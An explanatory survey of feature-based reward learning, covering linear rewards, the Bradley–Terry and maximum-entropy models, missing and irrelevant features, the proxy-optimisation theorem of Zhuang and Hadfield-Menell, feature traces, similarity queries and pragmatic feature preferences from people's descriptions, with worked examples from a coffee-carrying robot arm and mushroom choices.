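# Reward features learned from people and proposed by language models

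## Rewards built from features, and what a missing feature does

A reward function is a rule that gives a machine's behaviour a numerical score, with higher scores for better behaviour. Robot arms, driving software and language models can all learn by adjusting what they do to raise that score. People find this rule hard to write down because they care about several aspects of a task at once and seldom know how much of one they would give up for another. Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers the rule from what people do and choose.

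Much of this work builds the reward out of features. A feature is a function that turns a state, a run of behaviour or a text into a number measuring one aspect of it, such as how close a cup of coffee comes to a laptop. The features available to a reward are its feature set, and the reward can depend only on what they measure. Traditionally, engineers chose features by hand. A robot can also learn some from a person, and a large language model can propose others from a description of the task.

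### The linear reward

A trajectory, written τ (tau), is the sequence of states and actions in one run of a system. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, simulate an arm that carries a coffee cup over a cluttered table. They record each trajectory as 21 waypoints of 109 numbers, or 2,289 numbers in all. Their features reduce these to four: the gripper's horizontal distance to a laptop, its horizontal distance to a person, its height above the table, and how upright the cup is.

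A linear reward adds up the features, each multiplied by a weight:

R(τ) = w·φ(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + w₂φ₂(τ) + … + wₖφₖ(τ)

Here φ(τ) (phi) is the list of k feature totals for the trajectory. The learner computes each feature at every state and sums the values, so two seconds beside the laptop count for twice as much as one. The weights w set how much each feature counts, and a negative weight penalizes the feature. Because the weights are constant, a linear reward trades features at a fixed rate. For example, with weights of −1 on path length and −2 on closeness to the laptop, avoiding one unit of closeness is always worth a detour of up to two units.

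Several early papers on learning from demonstrations used this form with hand-selected features, according to *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues point out in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) that a neural network could replace the weighted sum, but that the choice of features would still limit which rewards a robot can learn.

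### Inferring the weights from what people choose

Suppose that a person compares two trajectories, A and B. The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a method for paired comparisons, gives the chance that the person prefers B:

P(B over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

R(A) and R(B) are the two rewards, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Raising e to the power of each reward makes both terms positive, and dividing by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to one. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives B a probability of 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives it 0.95. The model allows for mistakes but makes them rarer as the difference in reward grows. Reward learning starts from the observed choices and looks for the weights that make those choices most probable.

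A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces to show how the task should go. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning, and it has an awkward feature of its own, namely that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by using a probability distribution over whole sequences of decisions. In the notation that later papers use, it reads:

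P(τ) = e^(βR(τ)) / Σ e^(βR(τ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have produced, and becomes an integral when trajectories vary continuously. β (beta) describes how reliably the person acts on their own reward. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best trajectory. The standard version fixes β at 1. "Maximum entropy" is the principle behind the formula, which is to assume nothing beyond what the demonstrations support.

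To fit the weights, the learner repeatedly takes the average feature totals in the demonstrations, subtracts the average totals that its current weights would produce, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. If the person's demonstrations stay further from the laptop than expected under the current reward, the weight on distance goes up. Computing the average under the current weights exactly would require summing over every possible trajectory, which is infeasible in realistic problems, so Bobu and colleagues estimate it from sampled trajectories.

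If the person chooses between only two trajectories and β is 1, this formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. A missing feature therefore harms both ways of learning in the same way.

### A robot that cannot measure closeness to the laptop

A robot has to carry coffee across a desk. Path A is short but passes over the laptop, and path B goes around it. The person's true weights are −1 on length and −2 on closeness to the laptop.

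| Path | Length | Closeness to laptop | True reward | Reward from length alone, weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | −18 | −10 |
| B | 12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

B leads by 6 under the true reward, so the person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or about 0.998. A robot whose only feature is length, with the correct weight of −1, puts A ahead by 2, so it predicts B with a probability of about 0.12, and the person then picks B.

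The robot can adjust only w, the weight on length. The two rewards are 10w and 12w, so the probability of B is 1/(1 + e^(−2w)). This exceeds one half only if w is positive, and doesn't reach 0.998 until w = 3. The robot can therefore make B the likely choice only by rewarding long paths. The update rule moves w in that direction. At w = −1, the expected length is about 10.2 and the observed length is 12, so the robot raises w, and it keeps doing so as long as the person keeps choosing B.

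The harm appears when the desk has no laptop. Given a direct path of length 10 and a detour of length 20, a robot with w = 3 prefers the detour by a margin of 30, while the person would prefer the direct path by a margin of 10. More comparisons near laptops reinforce the error. Comparisons on desks without one contradict it, but fitting w to both kinds gives a compromise that predicts neither well.

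The robot could also treat the choice as noise. If it keeps w at −1 and lets β vary, the best fit is β = 0, which models the choice as a coin toss. Bobu and colleagues use a low fitted β as a sign that no reward within the feature set can account for what the person did. The robot then asks for a new feature, which the person teaches by guiding the arm through examples called feature traces.

### Missing, poorly taught and irrelevant features

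In the coffee example, closeness to the laptop is a *missing feature* because the person cares about it but the feature set does not contain it. Adding it to the set is necessary but may not be enough, because the person's teaching may not show that it matters. Merker and colleagues describe a person who cares about the laptop but concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. Because the person cannot control everything at once, their demonstrations pass the laptop at all sorts of distances. Closeness is then a *poorly taught feature* (the paper's term is "underspecified").

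Merker and colleagues put this into the demonstration formula by giving each feature its own β:

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖwₖφₖ(τ))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and βᵢ measures how much attention the person paid to feature i while demonstrating. The weight wᵢ and the attention βᵢ enter only as a product, so if βᵢ is close to zero, every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well. We then can't tell from the demonstrations whether the person doesn't mind the laptop or minds but wasn't paying attention to it. Resolving this ambiguity requires new information about that feature, which ten more demonstrations given with the same divided attention would not provide.

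An *irrelevant feature* is one in the set that the person does not care about. Its true weight is zero, but a robot may infer a different weight from the data. Suppose an apple is on the far side of the desk and path B happens to pass near it. A robot with features for length and closeness to the apple can explain the choice of B as a preference for passing near the apple. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, put four such distractors into each of their two simulated scenes (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker in the coffee scene) and attribute the false weights on them to accidental correlations of this kind.

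The three failures need different repairs. A missing feature requires a larger feature set, a poorly taught one requires more teaching focused on it, and an irrelevant one requires a weight near zero. If a robot mistakes the poorly taught laptop feature for an irrelevant one, it will ignore a real concern, and the demonstrations will not reveal the error. The repairs also conflict, because each feature an engineer adds in case it matters creates another chance of an accidental correlation.

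### Hand-picked features or raw states

Learning a reward from a good hand-picked set of features takes little data. With four features there are only four weights to find, and a handful of comparisons can rule out most combinations. The learned weights also carry over to other scenes with the same features. The weakness, as with the coffee robot, is that the set may lack a feature the task needs. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) gives the example of a robot arm that arrives on a factory floor to attach chair legs. If the arm had features for the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair, ordinary Bayesian inference would find their weights. But nobody can expect a general-purpose arm to come with features for chairs.

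Their alternative is a neural network that reads the raw state (joint positions and object positions) and outputs a reward directly, so it can use anything the sensors record. Engineers can still add any features they have to the state, which makes the linear reward a special case of the network.

A flexible network that learns a reward from raw inputs needs more data, because each demonstration fits several explanations. A demonstration of a cup going around a laptop also shows a cup staying upright and following a curved path, and nothing in the network favours the explanation the person had in mind. Bobu and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. They compared a network trained on raw positions with a method that first learned each feature separately from an expert and then combined them. The raw network had 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations for rewards made of one, two and three features.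 It recovered the single-feature reward, which concerned only height above the table. On the others it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were, but not how to trade the features off against each other. In a related test, where the network was given two features and had to learn a third, its error did not fall steadily as demonstrations were added.

This is decent evidence about data and weaker evidence about omitted features. The experimenters built the true reward as a weighted sum of the same features that the rival method learned, so no feature was missing. If a person had cared about something else as well, the raw network would have had an advantage that the experiment could not measure. Learning features separately also does not fully avoid accidental patterns. Bobu and colleagues had trouble training features on positions and orientations together because of correlations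 in the raw state, and report results for training on one or the other.

### Normalised reward as a score

To judge a learned reward, experimenters usually fix a ground-truth reward in advance to stand for what the person wants. Comparing the values of the two rewards directly can mislead, because doubling every reward or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change which behaviour is best. Merker, Walker and Bobu use normalised reward in both of their papers. They rank a test set of trajectories by learned reward, average the ground-truth reward of the top 20, and scale the result by the range of ground-truth rewards across the whole test set. The test set contains 10,000 trajectories, a fifth of the 50,000 simulated.

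The score depends only on which trajectories the robot selects, so it can be high even when the weights are wrong. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues found that leaving height above the table untaught sometimes lowered the score only slightly at the start, because trajectories that did well on the other three features happened to do well on height too. In the coffee example, if the test set consists of paths A and B, the robot with a weight of +3 on length selects B, the better path, and gets a perfect score, even though its reward is wrong about length and ignores the laptop. Adding some empty desks to the test set would reveal the mistake about length, but no test set can reveal a concern that the experimenter left out of the ground truth.

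### When leaving something out is bound to do harm

The coffee robot went wrong because the missing feature corrupted the weight on another feature. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when omitting features makes optimisation harmful even if the reward is right about the direction of every feature it includes.

In their model the world has L attributes, and the person's utility U rises with every one of them. Resources are limited, so a constraint function C also rises with every attribute, and only states with C at or below zero are possible. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot receives a proxy, a substitute objective that depends on only J of the L attributes and rises with each of those. The robot changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, and pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value.

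A first theorem shows that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise an included one, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

That alone need not be a disaster, because the lowest level may be tolerable. In their main theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stronger guarantee, that for any level of utility u, however low, optimising any continuous proxy of this kind eventually brings the person down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They prove that this guarantee holds exactly when, for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either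 impossible or bad.

The core of the proof starts from a state with the highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. Compactness ensures that such a state exists. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state and putting the resources into an included one raises the proxy score. Possible states with higher scores therefore exist, and all of them are worth less than u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must end up in one of them, whatever algorithm it uses.

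Diminishing returns are the typical way to meet the compactness condition. The condition holds if U and C are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, the cost of raising any attribute never drops towards zero, and the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Without diminishing returns, the guarantee can fail. For example, if a person values the sum of two attributes and the constraint caps that same sum, a robot can keep trading one for the other forever without lowering the person's utility.

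Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. When the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops. The best state has all four attributes at 5, for a utility of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, a recommender that maximises the first two raises them to about 7.1 each and cuts the other two to zero, for a utility of about 14. The floor at zero limits the loss in this example. Utility can become "arbitrarily bad", as in the theorem, only if attributes can fall arbitrarily low. A coffee robot's floor is fairly high, because it can ruin a laptop only once.

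The result also assumes a fixed proxy and a robot that pursues it to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to this setting help. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, a suitable proxy makes every gain in proxy score a real gain. If the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals, an incomplete feature set can still be useful, because each new version can cover the attributes that matter most at that moment. Utility then improves as long as the robot moves slowly and sacrifices omitted attributes only where this serves the included ones. Without that last assumption, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

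### Four questions about a feature set

A feature set can fail at four separate points, and passing at one does not ensure passing at the next.

1. Is every concern in it? The theorem applies to concerns that are absent and that compete for resources with those that are present. Data on the existing features may hint at a gap, as a low β does, but cannot fill it.

2. Does each feature compute the concern it is named after? Bobu and colleagues and Merker and colleagues both use a feature called "laptop". In the first case it measures closeness within 0.3 metres and is zero beyond that; in the second it is distance, without any limit. Both ignore height, so a cup just above the keyboard counts the same as one held a metre over it.

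3. Are the weights right? Small errors can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) works through a case in which an agent can earn a large reward M at its real goal, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The learned reward mistakenly gives some credit to a stepping stone on the way. Staying on the stepping stone yields M/20 on average, which beats going for the goal, so the best policy under the learned reward never gets there.

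4. Does behaviour optimised for the reward satisfy the person? Optimisation seeks out extreme states, often ones that no demonstration or comparison covered. Normalised reward answers this question only as far as the ground-truth reward can stand in for the person, so a fuller answer has to come from people looking at what the system does.

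## Showing a robot a missing feature by hand

If a coffee robot cannot measure how close it is to the laptop, a person can teach it by moving its arm. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) described a robot that detects when a correction fits none of its features, stops, and asks the person to show it the missing feature. Bobu and colleagues extended the method in 2022 to robots that start with no features.

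### Feature traces instead of numbers

Bobu and colleagues reject the direct way to teach a feature, which is to ask a person for its value in many states and fit a function to the answers. Their reasons are that the robot would need a very large set of labels and that people are unreliable at giving exact values for what they care about. Most people could tell which of two cup positions is closer to a laptop, but few could say whether the closeness is 0.6 or 0.7.

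To teach the robot a missing feature, the person gives it a *feature trace*, a movement from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, along which the feature never rises. If φ(s) is the feature's value in state s, then φ(sᵢ) ≥ φ(sⱼ) whenever sᵢ comes before sⱼ. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and guides it outwards until they no longer mind where it is. They do this in several directions and from several heights, because repeating the same trace would teach the robot nothing new.

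The feature itself is a small neural network that reads the state and outputs one number. Training it takes four steps.

1. The program pairs every state in a trace with every later state. A trace of 10 states gives 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The average trace in the 2022 paper has 31 states (the 2021 paper gives 39 for what appear to be the same experiments), which makes 465 pairs per trace.

2. For each pair, the program computes how strongly the network ranks the earlier state s above the later state s′:

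   P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The loss for the pair is −log P. If the network assigns 1.5 to the earlier state and 0.5 to the later one, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the values are swapped, P is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

3. The program also pairs the start of each trace with the start of every other trace, and does the same with the ends. For these pairs the target probability is one half, so the loss is lowest when the two values are equal. Ten traces give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends.

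4. The program adjusts the network to lower both losses together. It also rescales the output to a fixed range, so that the weights of different features are comparable.

The ordered pairs far outnumber the pairs of starts and ends, so training could fit the ordered pairs well and the others poorly. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues include each pair of starts or ends five times and multiply its loss by ten.

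The pair counts overstate how much information the data contains. In a trace of 10 states, the nine comparisons between neighbours already imply the other 36. A trace is more valuable for the states it covers. A good demonstration never passes directly over the laptop, so it contains no examples of the worst states, while a trace starts in one.

### Why the start and end of a trace matter

The third step assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. Without that assumption, the feature's value could fall from 5 to 3 in one trace and from 2 to 0 in another. The order within each trace would be correct, but there would be no way to compare values between the two.

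Because each trace is assumed to fall from the same maximum feature value to the same minimum, the robot can learn from a trace's length how far the feature extends in that direction. For example, Bobu and colleagues taught a feature they call "proxemics", which measures how uncomfortably close the gripper is to a person and reaches three times as far in front of the person as to the side. The teacher makes longer traces in front and shorter ones at the side, so the robot learns that the feature extends further in front without anyone stating the ratio.

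Some features have no convenient path from their highest value to their lowest. A feature called "between objects" has a high value above either of two objects and a somewhat lower value on the line between them. A trace that starts halfway along that line has an intermediate starting value, so the person has to add a percentage for the feature's strength there. This requires the kind of numerical judgement that traces were meant to avoid, although the person gives at most two such numbers per trace.

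### Detecting that a correction fits no known feature

The robot also has to know when to ask. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a test based on wasted effort. Suppose the robot knows only about height above the table, and a person pushes the arm sideways to clear the laptop, which also lowers it a little. A much lighter push straight down would have lowered the arm by the same amount, so if the person cared only about height, most of the effort was wasted. The person was probably correcting something the robot doesn't measure.

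To apply the test, the robot first estimates the path the person wanted by spreading the push smoothly over its planned trajectory. It computes the features of that new path and then searches for the smallest push that would have produced the same features. The confidence estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest sufficient push, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. β̂ estimates the β in the demonstration formula from a single push. Halving the wasted effort doubles β̂.

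In the 2020 method, a robot with low confidence mostly ignored the correction. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a β̂ below 0.1 makes it pause and ask for traces. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It trains a new feature on the traces and adds it to the feature set with a weight of zero.
2. It returns to the correction that it could not explain and computes how the correction changed each feature total.
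3. It moves the weight in the direction of that change, w ← w + α(φ(τ′) − φ(τ)), where τ is the planned path, τ′ is the corrected one and α is a step size. It changes only the weight of the feature that moved most, which after teaching is the new one.
4. It plans a new path and carries on.

For example, if a push lowers total closeness to the laptop from 4 to 1 and the step size is 0.1, the weight on closeness goes from 0 to −0.3. Before the traces, the robot had no feature that explained this push well.

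### How reliable the detection is

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to each push a real robot arm once to change a particular feature, then analysed the pushes with and without that feature in the robot's set. The estimates were significantly higher with the feature (p = 0.0017) and close to zero without it. Estimates for known features varied widely because some people push more accurately than others, so a clumsy correction to a known feature could make the robot wrongly conclude that a feature was missing.

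In a second experiment, another 12 people corrected the robot while it worked. When they corrected something outside the feature set, the version that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one that trusted every correction (p = 0.001). When they corrected a known feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants' ratings of the two versions differed on unwanted learning, but not on whether the robot had done the task as they wanted. This is unsurprising, because ignoring a correction keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person meant. Feature traces address this by letting a person teach the robot the missing feature.

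A more serious weakness appeared when people gave full demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to carry a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, a concern the robot could not measure. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low, as it should be. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, which the robot could measure, and from those paths it concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The robot then has no reason to ask for a new feature, so it will keep avoiding laptops and will approach people whenever no laptop is nearby.

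More input from varied starting points can expose the mistake, as the remaining demonstrations partly did here. But each added feature is another chance of an accidental fit, so a robot that has learned many features should be slower to notice the next missing one. The two papers on feature traces evaluate the resulting features and rewards, but contain little about how often the 0.1 threshold catches a missing feature.

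### Teaching six features to a real arm

To test whether traces produce good features, Bobu and colleagues had an expert who knew how the algorithm worked teach a seven-joint Jaco arm six features: height above the table, tilt of the cup, closeness to a laptop, closeness to a laptop that had moved since training, "proxemics" and "between objects". The expert recorded 40 traces each for the moved laptop and "between objects", and 20 for each of the others. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace.

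Four traces were enough to learn height and closeness to the laptop. Errors generally fell as traces were added, and harder features needed more traces. The learned "between objects" feature had the right general shape but lacked its finer structure.

That failure occurred because the network had few traces to learn from and relied on coordinates that merely varied with the relevant ones. Its input was 27 coordinates, giving the positions of all the joints and objects. When the experimenters cut the input to the nine coordinates that mattered, the fine structure appeared. They had already cut down the full 97-number description of the arm. An automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientations as a feature's input was correct about 85% of the time. So the person's traces replace most of the engineer's work on a feature, but in these experiments somebody still decided which measurements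 could be relevant.

### Do better features give better rewards?

The rival method was again a network trained on raw states, a form of deep inverse reinforcement learning. In the first set of tests, both methods started with two known features and lacked a third, which was closeness to the laptop, height above the table or "proxemics". The true reward gave equal weight to the missing feature and one known feature. It gave no weight to the tilt of the cup, to test whether the methods could ignore an irrelevant feature. The network had up to ten demonstrations and the other method had up to ten traces. Demonstrations averaged 61 states each, so the network had more data.

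In the second set, the robot started with no features, and the true reward combined one, two or three. The expert gave ten traces per feature, then set the weights with as many demonstrations as there were features. The network received ten times as many demonstrations.

Bobu and colleagues repeated both sets with features taught by novices. The 12 novices taught online because of the pandemic, dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. They were between 18 and 30, all had technical backgrounds, and 11 were men. After practicing on one feature for ten minutes with feedback, each gave ten traces for height, laptop and "proxemics".

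| Features taught by traces | Teacher | Accuracy of the learned reward, compared with the raw-state network |
|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Expert, real arm | Better with any amount of data (p < 0.0001) |
| One missing feature | Novices, simulator | Better (p < 0.0001) |
| Every feature | Expert, real arm | Better overall (p < 0.0001) |
| Every feature | Novices, simulator | No significant difference |

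Accuracy here means agreement with the true reward across the arm's reachable states. The experimenters also planned paths between 100 pairs of start and goal positions using each expert-taught reward. When one feature was missing, the paths from the trace method scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). When the expert taught every feature, there was no significant difference across the three tasks. A significant difference appeared only after the experimenters left out the single-feature task (p = 0.0097). They chose this second analysis after seeing the first, so its result is weaker evidence.

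The novices' features were much closer to the true features than an untrained network's were (p < 0.0001). They did not differ significantly from features that experts had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), but with 12 people a real difference could easily have gone undetected, and Bobu and colleagues expect one. Teachers who did better than average on all three features were more confident of success before they saw any results, so people seem to have some sense of how well they are teaching.

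The last row of the table matters most for building a whole reward this way. When one feature is missing, the reward combines a noisy new feature with two exact ones, but when novices teach every feature, it combines the errors of all of them. Bobu and colleagues blame the simulator, since distances in three dimensions are hard to judge on a flat screen, and several participants complained about the mouse. They also point out that the rival network had expert demonstrations from the real arm. Both explanations are fair, and a study with novices on a physical robot could settle the matter. But the comparison also favored the novices, because an expert supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights.

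### Features that are hard to trace

To give a trace, a person must know which feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption, because the person has just corrected the robot and presumably knows why. That seems right when the robot is carrying a cup over a laptop. But the experimenters told the novices which features to teach, so the study shows that people can trace a feature once somebody has described it. The experimenters did not test whether people can work out for themselves what bothered them and then trace it.

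A person may know the feature and still find no movement that expresses it. Bobu and colleagues give comfort as an example of a feature too abstract to trace. A strict limit, such as never crossing a certain line, is awkward to trace because the feature's value jumps instead of changing gradually. Slowing down near fragile objects is also awkward because it is difficult to think of a varied set of traces for it. The method also defines a feature on single states and leaves out actions, so it can't capture a concern about the shape of the whole movement.

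The robot does not check a new feature before adding it to the reward, so a badly taught feature can make the result worse. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could reuse its confidence estimate to see whether its features, including the new one, explain the person's correction. They also suggest showing the person a picture of the feature, or behaviour based on it, and letting them accept or reject it.

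### Asking which behaviours are alike

People may care about things they cannot separate into teachable parts. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces traces with *similarity queries*, in which a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike, without having to name a feature. The idea is that two behaviours seem alike when they agree on everything that matters to the person, however different they look otherwise.

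Suppose one path goes around the left of the table and another around the right, but both stay low and well away from the laptop. Someone who cares about height and the laptop will call them similar, and the robot learns that it can ignore which side a path takes. If two paths are nearly identical except that the cup is upright in one and tilted in the other, someone who cares about spills will call them different, and the robot learns that it must keep track of tilt.

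A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in these experiments. The distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. If a person says that A and P are alike and N is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0)

where m is a margin. With a margin of 1, a distance of 1 between A and P and a distance of 3 between A and N, the loss is zero and the network can stay as it is. If N is only 1.5 away, the loss is 0.5, and training moves A and P together or N further off. Since neither of the two alike trajectories has a special role, the program adds a second term with A and P exchanged. Once the network is trained, the robot keeps it fixed and learns a particular person's reward on top of it, from ordinary preference queries and the Bradley–Terry model.

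The first tests used simulated people who judged similarity by four true features. A robot crossed a five-by-five grid in one environment, and a Jaco arm moved over a table in the other, where each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people answered between 100 and 1,000 similarity queries. The experimenters measured how much of the four features a network had captured by checking how well a weighted sum of its outputs could reproduce each one.

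On the grid, SIRL beat every alternative even with few queries. On the arm, 100 queries were too few to be useful, but with 500 or 1,000 SIRL again beat the alternatives. These included networks trained on the same number of preference queries, answered by one, 10 or 50 simulated people, and a network trained to compress trajectories without human input. A random, untrained network was often a better starting point for learning new rewards than one trained on preferences, probably because the preference data taught the trained network accidental correlations that it then had to unlearn.

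The gains were smaller with real people. Ten participants, most with technical backgrounds, each answered 100 similarity queries about a simulated arm, and the experimenters pooled the answers to train one network. Its outputs predicted the true features about twice as well as those of a random network. It also predicted participants' preferences better (p = 0.025), and still did so when it was trained without the similarity answers of the person being tested (p = 0.043). A new user can therefore benefit from other people's answers, which makes the method more practical.

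Bobu and colleagues reduced the scene to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop, and described both to the participants beforehand. They acknowledge that this "almost 'engineered'" what people paid attention to. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether similarity queries would reveal a concern that nobody had mentioned, which is the case where traces fall short.

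The answer to a query also reveals part of how the person weighs the features, which the robot was supposed to learn later. Suppose that trajectories A and B are equally far from the laptop but at different heights, while A and C are at the same height but at different distances from the laptop. Which pair is more alike depends on whether height or distance matters more, and some participants reported trouble trading the two off. A query can also reveal a concern only if the three trajectories differ on it, so if all three keep the cup upright, the answer can't show whether the person cares about spills.

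Finally, SIRL's six outputs are not labeled with what they measure. A person who has taught the laptop feature by hand can look at a plot of it over the table and see whether the high values are above the laptop. A SIRL output may mix height with distance, and there was some hint of this in the study, so a person can't check it against a single concern.

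## Asking people which features decided their choice

If the features already have names, a program can ask the person about them. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds such questions to the ordinary preference query. The person picks the better of two options, says which option is better on each feature, and describes in their own words what mattered. The running example is a forager choosing between mushrooms.

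### What one comparison leaves open

Suppose a forager prefers mushroom A, which is green, round and heavy, to mushroom B, which is brown, flat and light. She may like A for its colour, its shape, its weight or some combination of these. She may even dislike heavy mushrooms and have chosen A despite its weight, because of its colour and shape.

Suppose A scores 1 and B scores 0 on each feature, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. There are then 27 possible sets of weights. If her answers contain no errors, they narrow the 27 down as follows.

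| What the forager tells the program | Weights still possible (colour, shape, heaviness) |
|---|---|
| A is better | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1), (−1, 1, 1) |
| A is better, and so are its colour and its shape | (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, −1) |
| The same, and heaviness doesn't matter | (1, 1, 0) |

The choice alone leaves ten candidates. A program that fits the Bradley–Terry model to only that choice, with all three weights starting at zero, will raise them equally and so favour heavy mushrooms without good reason.

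The feature answers give the direction of each preference but not its strength. If the weights could take more values, the answers would still not show whether colour matters more to her than shape. Only comparisons in which she prefers the colour of one option and the shape of the other can show that.

### Learning from both kinds of answer

Peng and colleagues train the reward on a weighted sum of two losses:

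loss = (1 − β) × comparison loss + β × feature loss

The comparison loss is the usual −log P(A over B), summed over all comparisons. The feature loss has the same form but compares the learned rewards for single feature values, such as green and brown, instead of for whole mushrooms.

Here β is the share of the loss that comes from the feature answers, not the β that measures how reliably a person acts. Of the values Peng and colleagues tried, 0.5 worked best. Each feature has its own predictor, which learns the rewards for that feature's values, and a final layer combines the predictors' outputs into one reward.

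The method assumes that a person's preference breaks down into preferences about features. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of a person who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about the bounciness, colour or size of balls.

### Treating silence as an answer

In the paper's formal set-up, a feature answer is either "A" or "B". A forager who doesn't care about heaviness can't answer truthfully about it, and a guess could make heaviness count when it shouldn't. But if her description gives colour and shape as the reasons for her choice, a listener would normally conclude that heaviness didn't matter. Linguists call this kind of inference pragmatic because it relies on what a cooperative speaker would have said as well as on the words themselves.

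To turn the inference into training data, the program swaps the unmentioned features between the two options and keeps her answer. It creates a green, round, *light* mushroom and a brown, flat, *heavy* one, and records that she prefers the green one.

To see what this does, fix the weights on colour and shape at 1 and vary the weight on heaviness.

| Weight on heaviness | Loss on the original comparison | Loss with the swapped comparison added |
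|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The original comparison alone raises the weight on heaviness, but a weight of zero best explains the original and swapped comparisons together. The swapped comparison implies only that heaviness can't outweigh colour and shape combined, so a forager who mildly likes heavy mushrooms would still choose the green one. Training still moves the weight on heaviness to zero until other comparisons show that heaviness matters to her.

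One description can generate many swaps. If a person leaves k differing features unmentioned, there are 2^k − 1 ways to swap some or all of them. With six differing features, a person who mentions one produces 31 extra comparisons, a person who mentions three produces 7, and a person who mentions all six produces none. The method should therefore help most when few features matter. It can also produce the most false comparisons in that case, because if one of the five unmentioned features did matter, 16 of the 31 extra comparisons swap it and may be false.

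### Simulated foragers and real descriptions

Peng and colleagues tested the method on linear bandits, where a learner picks one option from a set and receives a reward that is linear in the option's features. Each choice is separate, so there are no trajectories to learn from.

In the vision task, mushrooms had six features (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. The experimenters fixed six ground-truth rewards, of which two depended on all six features, two on three features and two on a single feature. A simulated forager answered every question perfectly. The experimenters scored each learned reward by the probability it assigned to the mushroom that was best under the ground-truth reward.

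The model needed the fewest examples when it learned from comparisons, feature answers and swaps together, and it did worst with comparisons alone. Removing either the feature answers or the swaps made the results slightly worse. The gap was widest when few features mattered, as expected from the number of swaps.

The language task used flights with eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. Its 20 reward functions came from an existing dataset in which people had written descriptions of preferences assigned to them. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, converted each description into a list of the features that mattered. Although the descriptions were messy, the full method again learned an accurate reward from fewer examples than it took with comparisons alone. But GPT-4 could choose only among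 the eight features, so it would have missed any reason outside that list.

### Thirty-six people and a printed reward function

For the human study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people through Prolific, an online crowdsourcing site, and split them into three groups of 12. One group only compared mushrooms, another also answered the feature questions, and a third did both and also wrote descriptions. Everyone answered 30 queries, five for each of the six mushroom rewards.

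Reward models trained on the full set of answers were more accurate than those trained on comparisons alone, especially when few features mattered. Peng and colleagues show this result in learning curves, with error bands from five training runs per reward. The bands don't measure how much participants differed from one another.

The participants also rated the task, and the experimenters timed them.

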